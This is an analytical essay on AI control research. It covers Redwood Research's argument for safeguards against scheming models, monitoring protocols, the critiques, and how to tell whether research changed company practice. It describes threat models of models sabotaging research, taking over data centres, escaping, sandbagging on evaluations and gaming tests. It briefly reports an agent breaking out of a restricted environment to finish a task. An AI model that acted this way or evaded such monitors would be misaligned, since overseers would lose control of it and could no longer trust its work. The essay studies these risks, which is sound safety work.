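# AI control as a test of whether theory-led safety research reaches practice

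## What is AI control, and where did the idea come from?

AI control is the branch of AI safety research that studies safeguards meant to hold even if the AI system is trying to defeat them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched it as a research programme with a paper in late 2023. Most safety research tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. Control researchers plan for the possibility that this may fail without anyone noticing, and look for ways to keep using a system with the wrong goals without a catastrophe.

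AI control is a good test case for whether safety research that begins from theory can reach practice. Its founders argued from what future AI systems might do, before anyone had caught a deployed system doing it, and they addressed their conclusions to a handful of companies that had no obligation to listen. Showing that this research reached practice requires evidence that those companies now guard their own AI systems in the way the founders proposed, and that they do so because of the research.

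### Agents at work inside AI companies

An AI agent is a system, nowadays usually a large language model connected to software tools, that works through a task in many steps. It runs commands, edits files, and uses the results to choose its next step. A person normally reads a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, but an agent often acts before anyone has checked what it is doing. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights that report's warning that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

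Control researchers care most about agents in internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own AI systems for its own work, including before release. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, described this kind of work in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. An agent gets a research question, writes code, runs experiments, reads the literature and returns a paper for the company's internal archive, or perhaps data for training a later model. Shlegeris imagined a company in 2028 with about 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each working about 15 times faster than a person. To be useful, the agents would need permission to change the company's code and run experiments on its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), which no AI company gives to a stranger.

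An AI system is misaligned if it pursues ends its developers did not intend. Scheming is a worse case, in which a misaligned system hides its aims so that it can pursue them later. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, first posted in January 2024, is the standard statement of the argument for control. The essay defines a schemer more strictly, as an AI that chooses its actions to maximise its chance of eventually seizing power. It takes the term from earlier writing by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, and treats it as nearly the same thing as "deceptive alignment", Evan Hubinger's term from 2019.

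Scheming differs from other faults because it undermines testing. Engineers test a system on the assumption that its behaviour in the test is evidence of how it will behave in use. A schemer would behave well in the test because it was being tested, and might also sabotage its developers' safety experiments.

Shlegeris worried less about a model escaping onto the internet than about one that took over the company's own data centre. An escaped model has no money and has to find computers to run on, whereas a model that stays already has hardware for 100,000 copies of itself within reach and may help train its successors. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, distinguished acute harms of this sort from chronic ones, where agents do subtly poor work for months and no single action gives them away. Acute attacks are rare, but a company would learn a great deal about every copy of a model from one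 confirmed case. By April 2026 chronic harm had become researchers' main concern, judging by Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a journalist's account of that month's conference on control, where sabotage of research seemed to be the most prominent scenario.

### What a system wants and what it can do

The idea of restraining an AI system is much older than the research programme. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how developers could get a system far more intelligent than themselves to do what they wanted. He treated this as a new version of the principal–agent problem, the difficulty a sponsor has in getting an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. He argued that watching how the system behaved would not be enough, and divided the remaining methods into motivation selection and capability control. According to the Effective Altruism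 Forum's entry *Motivation selection method*, motivation selection tries to influence what the AI wants to do, while capability control tries to restrict what it can do. Motivation selection developed into what researchers now call alignment.

Bostrom's catalogue of capability controls is worth having in view, because parts of it survive in present practice. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter from December 2014, lists them:

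- boxing, which keeps contact between the system and the outside world to a minimum
- incentives, which arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays
- stunting, which limits its abilities or its information
- tripwires, which test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line, sometimes with a "honey pot" as bait
- anthropic capture, the oddest of them, which relies on the system suspecting that it lives in a simulation and behaving as the simulators would reward

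Few people at the time thought developers could rely heavily on such methods. Bostrom recommended them only as a supplement to work on motivation. The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2014 summary carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stressed that developers would need either kind of method in place before a system became superintelligent, since afterwards it might be too late. A more practical complaint, in the reading-group guide, was that boxing, stunting and tripwires seemed only to stall a superintelligence, and while its owners held it back, somebody less careful would build another without the restraints.

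The same guide then raised the possibility that this was too pessimistic. A constrained system might still do useful work, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had already outlined a way to get an unfriendly AI to solve certain kinds of problem safely. The guide's suggestions for further research included devising uses for a malicious but constrained AI, which is close to a description of AI control, nine years early.

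Redwood Research applied the idea to systems weaker than the superintelligence Bostrom wrote about, where it had a chance of working. Its essay focused on what it called early transformatively useful AI, meaning the first systems able to reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. Such systems would be dangerous without countermeasures, but perhaps not clever enough to defeat every countermeasure. Redwood conceded that control would fail against arbitrarily powerful models and that something else, most obviously alignment, would eventually have to take over. It also changed the purpose from keeping a system away from the world, as a box does, to having it work inside the company with wide permissions, under conditions that made betrayal unlikely to succeed.

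Bostrom's "control problem" covers both of his families of methods, so a 2015 paper on the control problem may be entirely about giving machines good values. "AI control" in the present sense is narrower.

### Supposing that the model is scheming

Researchers in AI control start by assuming that a model is actively trying to get round whatever safeguard a company relies on, then ask whether the safeguard would still work. FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a write-up of the April 2026 conference by one of its two hosts, applies this question to every stage from training through testing to deployment.

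Redwood Research presented control as a second line of defence after alignment. Alignment is meant to ensure that models are not scheming, and control is meant to ensure that a scheming model could not get past the safety measures. If a company has both, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. Redwood thought control deserved investment at least similar to alignment's.

The case for that much investment rests on the claim that a model's abilities are easier to measure than its intentions. Nobody knew how to show that a well-behaved model was not merely acting, because a scheming model would display the same good behaviour. Whether a model could defeat a given safeguard depends on its abilities, which developers have some practice in measuring. They can have a red team, people who play the attacker, look for the best available attack, and then test whether the model could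 carry it out. Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a short page on the programme, also distinguishes a model's capability to subvert the safeguards from its propensity to do so. Redwood Research wrote that if its evaluations put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1 per cent, the true figure was probably more like 5 to 20 per cent, because the evaluation itself might have missed something.

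Redwood also set an easier standard for success. The safeguards need to prevent a catastrophe only until the company catches a model in the act, which itself counts as a success. Redwood reasoned that after a clear case, a company would be far more willing to shut its systems down until it had a credible solution. This approach uses Bostrom's tripwires and honey pots in a more hopeful role.

Much of this reasoning comes from computer security, as Redwood has acknowledged. A security-conscious company assumes that a few employees are disloyal and limits the damage they can do, rather than trying to prove that everyone is loyal. Security specialists call the risk from people with legitimate access an insider threat. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris described how AI models differ from human insiders. Probably fewer than 1 per cent of Google's employees are spies, so when one employee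 proposes something sensitive, a second can review it and is unlikely to be a spy too. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the others probably are too. On the other hand, spies can talk to their handlers after work, whereas a company controls almost everything that enters and leaves its models. It can also test the same model thousands of times with staged temptations, and what the company learns applies to every copy.

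Control researchers study measures ranging from ordinary security to human audits. In one, trusted monitoring, a weaker model judged unlikely to be scheming checks a stronger model's work. In another, untrusted monitoring, the model doing the checking might itself be scheming. A third, resampling, means asking a model for the same step again before deciding whether to act on it. Redwood's founding paper of 2023, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, proposed that developers have weaker, trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted ones.

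### An argument ahead of its evidence

Control was conceptual research in that, by its founders' own account, the threat it addressed did not yet exist. In a January 2024 essay, Redwood Research wrote that some models, including GPT-4, were not capable enough to be plausible schemers. Redwood considered what would follow if later models were both much more capable and badly misaligned, and urged companies to prepare for that possibility.

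The conceptual work included experiments. The 2023 paper was an experiment in a simple programming setting, and it came out shortly before the essay that set its results in a wider argument. But experiments in this field need a stand-in for the misaligned model. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual method, in which a red team uses proxy models and environments to simulate what would happen if a misaligned model were in use. The results can show whether a safeguard is weak or strong against a given attack, but not whether anyone will ever face such an attacker. The field relied on argument to make that case, and still does.

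Machine learning researchers who heard the case for worrying about AI takeover often proposed something like control on the spot, but the people already worried about takeover had long since rejected the idea. Redwood thought the rejection was fair, because the proposals usually ignored the hard part, that many powerful systems might collude and try to avoid detection. Redwood claimed that control could work even under those assumptions if companies put in substantial effort.

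Shlegeris gave 80,000 Hours two reasons why the mood had changed. First, when advanced AI might have been ten years off or fifty, it was sensible to think about the endpoint, superintelligence. Once very capable and dangerous systems seemed plausible within two to seven years, the period before superintelligence needed its own plan. Second, safety researchers used to picture strict regulation and companies that would stop if a model looked dangerous, and he no longer expected either. He thought a company might well keep using a model it considered more than 5 per cent likely to be scheming, for fear of careless competitors. He could list about forty measures, none of which seemed that hard, that would together probably remove much of the problem, but he had "updated drastically downward" on how many of them AI companies would have the time or appetite for. On that view, the obstacle was less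 inventing safety measures than getting companies to adopt them, and whether companies adopt them can be checked.

The evidence does not yet fully support the argument. FAR.AI reported in May 2026 that OpenAI, which by then monitored its internal coding agents, had found other kinds of misbehaviour but had not observed scheming. The keynote speakers at the April conference largely agreed that most of the risk still lay ahead. Several speakers planned around a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of an automated coder by mid-2028 and artificial superintelligence by mid-2029. The group's model gives timelines that early a one-in-four chance. *ControlConf 2026* also reports that the subject is widening. Alex Mallen of Redwood spoke about "fitness seekers", models that mostly aim to score well on the current task and could do serious damage without any long-term plan. Safeguards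 built for schemers may or may not work on them.

### From one paper to a small field

According to Redwood Research's *AI Control Reading List*, people had discussed the basic idea of AI control for some time, but publications on it increased markedly from late 2023. In January 2024, Redwood knew of no research other than its own paper that explicitly demonstrated a control evaluation.

The UK government was the first large institution to take up AI control. Around March 2025, UK AISI was hiring scientists and engineers for a Control team alongside an Alignment team, and called control "a nascent field". It had also set up a Challenge Fund, which offered academics and nonprofits grants of up to £200,000 for safety and security research in general, not just control. From April to December 2025, UK AISI released at least four pieces of work under the heading of control, including ControlArena,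 a software library for running control experiments.

Redwood, FAR.AI and the institute held the first ControlConf in London on 27 and 28 March 2025. FAR.AI's event page, *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), lists nineteen sessions, and judging by their titles, the field was still working out its scope. Aryan Bhatt spoke on resampling and Tomek Korbak on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Steve Kelly joined a conversation about computer security, and Kathleen Finlinson spoke about the welfare of AI systems. Fabien Roger spoke on the hopes and difficulties of using control in production, so the first conference already addressed practice. Alexander Meinke's talk was titled "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming". Fourteen months after Redwood's essay, researchers were presenting evidence about models' capacity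 to scheme, which is weaker than evidence that a deployed model does so.

Companies had also begun to build teams, though unevenly. FAR.AI describes the field in early 2025 as scattered papers, a few blog posts and dedicated teams at only two places, the UK institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Transformer reports that control is one of seven core focus areas of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two groups that worked broadly on alignment, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and it has said that alignment work now runs throughout the organisation.

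The second ControlConf took place in Berkeley on 18 and 19 April 2026 and drew 200 people. In *Announcing ControlConf 2026*, the organisers argued that the subject had become urgent because agents had improved so much that the safety of real deployments would soon depend on control techniques. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic described what their companies had in place, and speakers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discussed how outsiders might check it. FAR.AI concluded that control "is now a real field". As a co-host it has an interest in saying so, but the speakers' list partly supports the claim, since a year earlier companies had much less to describe and outsiders had much less to check.

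Before the Berkeley meeting, newcomers could get involved with less commitment through Apart Research's *AI Control Hackathon 2026*, a weekend event advertised for more than 500 participants worldwide, with a $2,000 prize pool and a paid trip to ControlConf for the winners. Redwood co-organised it, and the listing for Roger's online talk, Apart Research's *HackTalk*, shows 653 people registered. A weekend event can easily attract that much interest, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many people work on AI control for a living.

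Far fewer people seem to hold permanent posts. In September 2026 the UK institute was recruiting for a new Control Red Team, whose job is to attack the monitors that companies use, including those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the job notice, UK AISI's *Control Red Team*, the team is part of a wider Red Team of about a dozen people, and new hires would be joining early.

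## Does the reasoning behind control hold up?

The argument for AI control has three steps:

1. Developers cannot rule out that a capable model is scheming.
2. Safeguards that hold against a model trying to defeat them should also hold against a model that is not trying.
3. Whether the safeguards hold depends on what the model can do, and developers can test abilities more easily than motives.

If all three are right, a company can use its models without first determining their goals. It can design its safeguards for the worst case and test them against the best attack it can find.

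### Ruling out scheming

The case for expecting scheming rests mainly on argument from first principles. The literature review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers several versions. Ajeya Cotra claimed in 2022 that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably end in people losing control of it. Dung reasoned that a misaligned system would try to disempower people because doing so helps with a wide range of goals. But scheming may be a poor way for a model to gain power, and training may select against the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do and an honest model can skip. It is hard to derive a probability of scheming from these arguments.

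The argument for control assumes only that developers cannot tell a schemer from an honest model, and there is some evidence for that. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". Redwood Research knew of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which was to show that a model was not capable enough to scheme, and this will stop working as models become more capable.

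Still, failing to rule something out is a weak reason to spend money on it. The risk is a product:

P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe, given scheming)

Control reduces only the last term, the chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming. Suppose a company thinks its model is 10 per cent likely to be scheming, and its safeguards have done well enough in testing to qualify for Redwood's corrected estimate of a 5 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then 0.5 to 2 per cent, which is high for a catastrophe. A company that thinks scheming is a hundred times less likely would calculate a hundredth of that risk, and the argument for control gives it no reason to reconsider how likely scheming is.

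The same uncertainty also causes trouble for trusted monitoring, which needs a model that developers judge unlikely to be scheming. Redwood Research wrote in 2024 that it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding with the others. In Redwood's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris doubted that the idea of "trusting" a model would be robust enough to use by the time control was important. If he is right, companies may not be able to use one of the main tools of control when they need it.

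### Safeguards for the worst case

Shlegeris writes that control researchers usually assume the model is trying to get around the safeguards, knows exactly what they are, and has copies that can all follow one coordinated plan. He doubts that most of the risk lies in situations where every assumption holds. He makes these assumptions anyway, partly because a safeguard that works under them should also work when they are false. He compares this with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

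This reasoning holds for the outcomes that the red team was trying to cause, typically a single disaster such as the theft of a model or the takeover of a data centre. If a model cannot steal its own weights when it tries, it is very unlikely to do so by accident. But a good result is no evidence about harms that the test left out, which can include harms from ordinary mistakes or excess zeal. In 2026, for example, an overzealous OpenAI agent broke out of a restricted environment to finish a task.

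Alex Mallen's work on "fitness seekers", models that work mainly for the score, is the most developed account of misalignment without scheming. His 2026 Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, starts from things models already do to score well, such as writing code that fits only the test cases, training on the test data and playing down problems. Mallen thinks fitness seekers are safer than schemers in some respects, because developers can often satisfy them easily, one copy has little reason to help another, and they tend to misbehave where people can see it.

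He nevertheless describes four ways in which they could contribute to a catastrophe:

- They do "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever somebody might check and is poor elsewhere.
- Their motives may change during use, if one copy takes up an ambitious goal and passes it to others through shared memory.
- An outsider, human or AI, may bribe or manipulate them, because they are so cheap to satisfy.
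- Once they are capable enough, seizing power may become the surest way to secure even a modest goal.

Mallen agrees that safeguards built for schemers also protect against early fitness seekers. One of them, untrusted monitoring, works better against fitness seekers, because a monitor that wants only its own reward has no obvious reason to cover for the model it checks. But he says control does nothing about sloppy work. His remedies for that are better reward signals in training, or satisfying the model's easily met preferences so that it has less reason to cheat.

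Fitness seekers also weaken the part of the argument about what happens after a model is caught. Redwood expects that a company would shut its systems down after catching a model in the act, which is reasonable if the model was caught plotting. The models Mallen describes would misbehave often and visibly without ever doing anything damning enough to make people much more cautious. Transformer reported a similar worry at the April 2026 conference, that companies would come to dismiss alarming incidents that had done little damage.

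Designing for the worst case can also lead researchers to underrate measures that take few resources. For example, untrusted monitoring may work very well if models cannot collude perfectly, but it will look poor in a test that assumes they can. Shlegeris believed that about half of control research should keep the conservative assumptions, but said he was less enthusiastic about them than a year earlier.

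### Testing abilities

A control evaluation estimates how often a model could get past a given set of safeguards if it followed the best plan a red team could supply. Researchers do not assume the model has unlimited skill. In Redwood's 2023 experiment, some attacks got past every safeguard. The researchers measured how often this happened and used that rate as a cautious estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the safeguards were worthless.

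The estimate depends on the attacks the red team finds, so the red team has to be at least as good at finding them as a scheming model would be. Redwood Research thought this was achievable for early systems. People can work on an attack for a long time, learn from failed attempts and try again, whereas a model that fails once may have given itself away.

A scheming model might also deliberately perform badly on tests. Shlegeris proposes training the model on the dangerous task, using examples of good performance, so that it cannot easily hold back. But too much training teaches the model skills it did not have, and the test then overstates the danger. He saw no good way to test some abilities, including how well separate copies could coordinate without communicating. This was another reason he assumed the worst about those abilities, since developers then do not have to measure them.

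The claim that control is easier to test than motive therefore holds up. Developers can train a model to try its hardest at an attack, see how far it gets, and improve the test if it is weak. They have no equivalent for motive. FAR.AI's *ControlConf 2026* calls this shift from asking what a model wants to asking what it could do the most valuable thing about control. Testing control is still hard, though. Redwood compared the difficulty to that of assessing security against human attackers, and said the work would take competent, well-resourced people with strong support from the company whose model they were testing.

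### How long control has to last

Control's supporters concede that it stops working once models are capable enough, because it relies on human reviewers and trusted models, whose abilities are limited. As the newest model becomes much more capable than both, they can no longer check its work, and eventually they cannot tell whether the safeguards hold.

Redwood expects AI systems to become very dangerous, and useful enough to speed up research perhaps thirtyfold, before they become impossible to control. Its main reason is that the most valuable work, such as safety research and computer security, does not seem to need wildly superhuman skill at hacking or persuasion. Redwood admitted that the rest of its optimism was harder to justify briefly. That optimism came from thinking through many cases and finding that a careful company usually seemed to have an answer.

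Redwood Research also gave an example to show why a limited period might be enough. Suppose a company needs research that would take it thirty years without AI, and setting up its safeguards takes three months. An AI that speeds research up thirty times does the work in one year, so the whole job takes fifteen months. An AI that speeds it up 3,000 times does the work in under four days, but the safeguards still take three months. The far more powerful system saves only about a year and may be much more dangerous.

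That is a good reason to stop at the weaker system for a while, if anyone can. Redwood thought that if companies developed AI as fast as possible, the period when AI is useful but still controllable might last only six months or a year, which is shorter than the fifteen months in its example. The defence therefore depends on somebody slowing down. Redwood hoped that the leading companies would be one to three years ahead of less careful rivals and would use the lead to hold off building anything uncontrollable. That depends on politics and competition, which control research can do little about.

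The period could also end early for technical reasons. Companies rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. According to *ControlConf 2026*, Aryan Bhatt warned at the April 2026 conference that many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if that reasoning stopped being readable.

Supporters therefore describe control as a complement to alignment. Transformer called it harm reduction that gives alignment researchers more time, though they have to finish before models become too capable for the safeguards. *Position* (2026) divides the work between control and alignment in the same way, though it discusses the wider idea of controllability, which includes being able to halt or redirect a system.

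### Research that looks right and is wrong

In January 2025 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He accepts that early transformative AI might scheme, and considers 2 to 20 per cent a sensible estimate of the chance that it does so successfully. But he argues that most of the lethal danger comes from superintelligence, and that early systems matter chiefly because somebody will ask them how to align it. He expects them to answer with "slop", research that looks fine but is wrong. An AI company would then believe it had solved alignment, build superintelligence, and discover the mistake too late.

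This can happen without scheming, so a monitor looking for sabotage would find nothing. It happens only if people are bad at recognising wrong answers, and Wentworth expects them to be. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test whether an alignment method works on it. In the discussion under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he pointed out that AI systems do best in fields such as mathematics and competitive programming, where people can easily check the answer. Where checking is hard, training rewards whatever appeals to the evaluators' biases. A system might therefore make real discoveries in physics and still produce slop about alignment.

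Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits, but it did not persuade him that control deserved less than about 20 per cent of safety research. He thought it plainly worth stopping a scheming model from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control, though he conceded that the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. Another supporter thought people might not need to align a superintelligence themselves, because they could aim for trustworthy systems that were well short of superintelligence but capable enough to take over safety research.

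About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

One reader illustrated the dispute with invented numbers. If early systems carry a 10 per cent risk and superintelligence a 99 per cent risk, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. In the example, a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk to 5 per cent, which raises the chance of survival to 0.95 per cent. A billion spent on alignment lowers the later risk to 98 per cent, which raises the chance of survival to 1.8 per cent. The reader concluded that both deserved billions, but on these figures the alignment money adds eighteen times as much to the chance of survival, which is close to Wentworth's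 argument. If both risks had started at 10 per cent and a billion dollars had halved either one, the two investments would have been equally good.

Redwood has since moved somewhat closer to Wentworth's view. Mallen's worry about "Potemkin work" is nearly the same as Wentworth's, and he cites Wentworth for it and calls it perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness seeking. He adds that sloppy AI labour probably hurts safety research more than it hurts research that makes models more capable, because the latter is easier to check by experiment. Wentworth's objection concerns how much of the field's attention control deserves, and it doesn't refute any of the three steps. On the question of attention, his case is the stronger one so far, if only because nobody has answered it in detail.

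### Making unsafe models usable

If control works, a company can keep using a model it does not trust. Redwood Research openly accepted this. It preferred to have alignment as well, but said there might be circumstances, such as when holding back carried a massive risk, in which a company should deploy a model it knew to be catastrophically misaligned and rely on control alone. Critics' worry that control could become a licence to deploy untrusted models therefore has some basis in Redwood's own position.

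Jan Kulveit made a subtler version of the complaint in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025). Kulveit argued that the world already has many ways of resisting a takeover, so a fairly weak rogue system would probably fail in public and frighten people into acting. With control, a company would stop the same system quietly and then announce that its safety measures had worked as designed. Kulveit compared control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones. People feel safe, build near the river, and lose more when a large flood comes.

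A supporter of control replied to him in the comments that the most dangerous things a model could do, such as running unmonitored copies of itself or sabotaging research, would not be visible to the public, so the company would either catch them internally or miss them. The one exception was escape, where letting things go further might cause more alarm. But the model would have to be strong enough to get out and do obvious damage yet too weak to have much chance of taking over, which the supporter thought unlikely. The supporter also thought it would be odd if not looking for misbehaviour were the best way to gather evidence of it.

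Kulveit replied that it matters who has the evidence. He argued that aviation became safe after fatal accidents had made known faults a matter of public regulation, whereas a company's safety team might be the only people who learn of an attempted sabotage. This is a good point, but it is a much stronger case for making companies disclose what their monitors catch than for not having monitors.

Whether control does harm by giving companies licence to deploy risky models depends a lot on what they would have done without it. Shlegeris knew that many people worried about AI preferred a simpler rule that nobody should build or deploy a very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned. He agreed that this rule was more cautious, but thought control was much more achievable in the political situation he expected. If he is right that companies would go ahead regardless, control makes a bad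 situation safer, but it does harm if a company would otherwise have stopped.

### Willingness to pay

According to *ControlConf 2026*, the opening talk at the April 2026 conference raised the possibility that the field is limited by how much capability companies will give up for safety, rather than by a shortage of techniques. Shlegeris had told 80,000 Hours something similar.

Redwood Research said in 2024 that companies could meet its standard for early systems without any fundamental breakthrough, which implies that most of what remained was effort and money. It guessed that control might take 10 per cent of a company's resources by the time AI had doubled the speed of the company's work. Shlegeris later reported in Redwood's essay on conservative assumptions that all the AI companies considered his level of caution too costly. He thought it more likely than not that, if AI surpassed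 human abilities within five years, no leading company would have a plan that clearly kept the risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent a year.

Supporters reply that companies' unwillingness to spend much on safety makes cheap techniques more valuable. In the exchange with Wentworth's readers, Shlegeris defended work that gets more safety for a given loss of usefulness, and thought it would probably be worthwhile across many different futures. A company that will spend only 1 per cent of its budget on safeguards is better off if researchers have worked out which ones to buy. The reply is fair, but it lowers the goal from the demonstrated level of safety sought in the 2024 essay to whatever improvement companies will tolerate.

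### Use without belief

Control can be useful to people who never accepted its premise, whether or not the argument for it is sound. An engineering manager who finds scheming far-fetched may still have agents that cheat on tests or exceed their permissions, and a monitor that reads their actions will catch some of this. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that control could reduce a broad set of risks, even though control researchers worry mostly about agents with covert aims. It compared testing an agent to running a background check on a new employee, which is worth doing but does not replace other precautions.

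OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents fits this pattern. It found no scheming but did find other misbehaviour. That result is a good reason to keep the monitor, but the company can infer little from it about whether a later model will scheme, because a careful schemer would also leave no evidence.

However, sceptics and believers would probably pay for different things. A sceptic wants a monitor that catches common faults cheaply, and can judge it by what it catches. A believer also wants red teams that train models to attack the safeguards, protection for the monitor against the models it watches, and a budget for an event that has not happened yet. A company that doubts the premise has little reason to pay for any of these three additions.

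## What would show that research had changed practice?

A company can monitor its agents even if its staff don't believe in scheming and have never read a control paper. Evidence that a safeguard is in use therefore doesn't show by itself that the research changed practice. That also depends on what the company would have done without the research, which nobody can observe directly.

### From a citation to fewer incidents

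Evidence that a company has taken up an idea ranges from a footnote to a measured fall in harm. In rough order of strength:

| Evidence | Document that would prove it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff cite the research | A company paper or model report with the reference in it | The writers may have added the reference after doing the work |
| 2. A policy names the safeguard | A dated safety policy that says who is responsible for it | Nobody may have carried it out |
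| 3. Engineers build a prototype | A technical report with test results | It may never have run on real work |
| 4. The safeguard runs in production | Dated logs from agents doing the company's own work | It may watch only one team or one tool |
| 5. It covers most activity | A count of monitored sessions and of all sessions | Nobody may read the alerts |
| 6. Staff act on what it flags | Incident records showing the alert, the decision and the time between them | The company may publish only its successes |
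| 7. Outsiders check it | A report by evaluators who saw the logs and chose their own tests | Real misbehaviour may differ from the tests |
| 8. It reduces harm | A comparison of serious incidents with and without the safeguard | Something else may have changed at the same time |

The order is not strict. A small company might run a monitor for months before anyone writes a policy on it, and outsiders can test a prototype. But weak evidence cannot replace strong evidence, because a company can have a policy that promises trusted monitoring when nobody has built any.

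Coverage, the share of AI activity that is monitored, depends heavily on what the company counts as activity. A company that monitors 900,000 of the million agent sessions in its main coding tool could truthfully report coverage of 90 per cent. But if engineers start another million unmonitored sessions from their own scripts, coverage across all the company's agent sessions is 45 per cent. A coverage figure is therefore of little use without a list of the ways staff can start an agent.

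Monitoring with full coverage can still have poor recall, which is the share of misaligned behaviour that it catches. A company can't work out recall from its alerts alone, because it doesn't know how many cases it missed, so it has to plant some known cases. If a red team hides 100 staged attacks among ordinary sessions and the monitor flags 70, recall on those attacks is 70 per cent. Recall on real attacks may be lower, since the red team may not have thought of the attack that the model would choose.

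A company could meet all eight standards without having been influenced by control research. The table measures only adoption, and tracing where the idea came from would take historical research.

### Weapons, tape recorders and open-heart surgery

Research funders argued over a similar question in the 1960s and 1970s, and their attempts to answer it are a useful warning. The US Department of Defense investigated how much its weapons owed to recent research and who had paid for that research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969.

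Teams of military and civilian specialists searched 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and two naval mines, for science or technology that earlier equipment for the same job had not used. They traced each novelty back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested whether it was feasible. The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found.

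The results favoured research with a purpose. Of the events, 61 per cent aimed to meet a specific weapon requirement. More than 85 per cent of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Basic research commissioned to solve a particular problem was used in a weapon about nine years after it was conceived, while some basic research without such a purpose took 20 years or more.

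After interim results came out in 1966, the National Science Foundation, which funds much research with no application in view, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid. The investigators charted the history of each innovation and sorted the events into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. They concluded that all five innovations originated in non-mission research, which accounted for about 70 per cent of the events. These non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and the earliest dated from the 1850s.

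Two American medical scientists, Comroe and Dripps, were not satisfied with either study. In *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (1974), they complained that the replies to Hindsight, including the National Science Foundation's, all relied on examples that their authors had picked. They asked physicians and surgeons which advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945 had most helped their patients. Open-heart surgery came first on almost every list.

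For each advance, Comroe and Dripps worked backwards, asking what people had to learn first. A surgeon cannot stop a patient's heart without a machine to pump and oxygenate the blood. The machine is useless if the blood clots, so surgeons also needed heparin, which physiologists had discovered while studying how clotting works. Comroe and Dripps identified 25 bodies of knowledge that open-heart surgery required. One was electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, whose history they began with Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

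A 1976 study in *Science* selected 529 key articles behind ten clinical advances. According to the summary in *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), 41 per cent of the articles had no clinical aim when written, and 62 per cent reported basic research.

### How the design produced the verdict

So Hindsight's results favored research aimed at a known problem, and the other two studies' results favored research that wasn't. Medicine may differ from weapons, but much of the disagreement comes from how far back the investigators looked and what they counted.

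The Hindsight teams left out everything before the end of the Second World War, and their main period, from 1945 to 1963, covered 18 years. Research that takes 20 years or more to reach a weapon would mostly fall outside that period, however important it was. Comroe and Dripps were willing to go back two centuries, and anyone who goes back that far will find people who had no idea what their work would lead to. The cut-off may not explain everything, since the events that the Hindsight teams found became rarer going back towards 1945. But a second, older cluster could still lie beyond the cut-off, where TRACES put the peak of non-mission research.

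What the investigators counted mattered at least as much. A Hindsight event had to help explain why a weapon was better than its predecessor, so Newton's laws could never qualify, because the predecessor relied on them too. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged this and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of science as a whole. Comroe and Dripps counted anything essential, new or not. Their unit was the published article, so their figures would leave out a technician who made a pump reliable but never wrote it up.

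The two studies also defined basic research differently. Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if the investigator was looking for the mechanism behind an effect, even with a clinical problem in mind. A physiologist's work on clotting, done because a surgeon needed a better pump, would have counted towards their 62 per cent. Under Hindsight's definitions, the same work would have been directed research and so evidence for the opposite conclusion.

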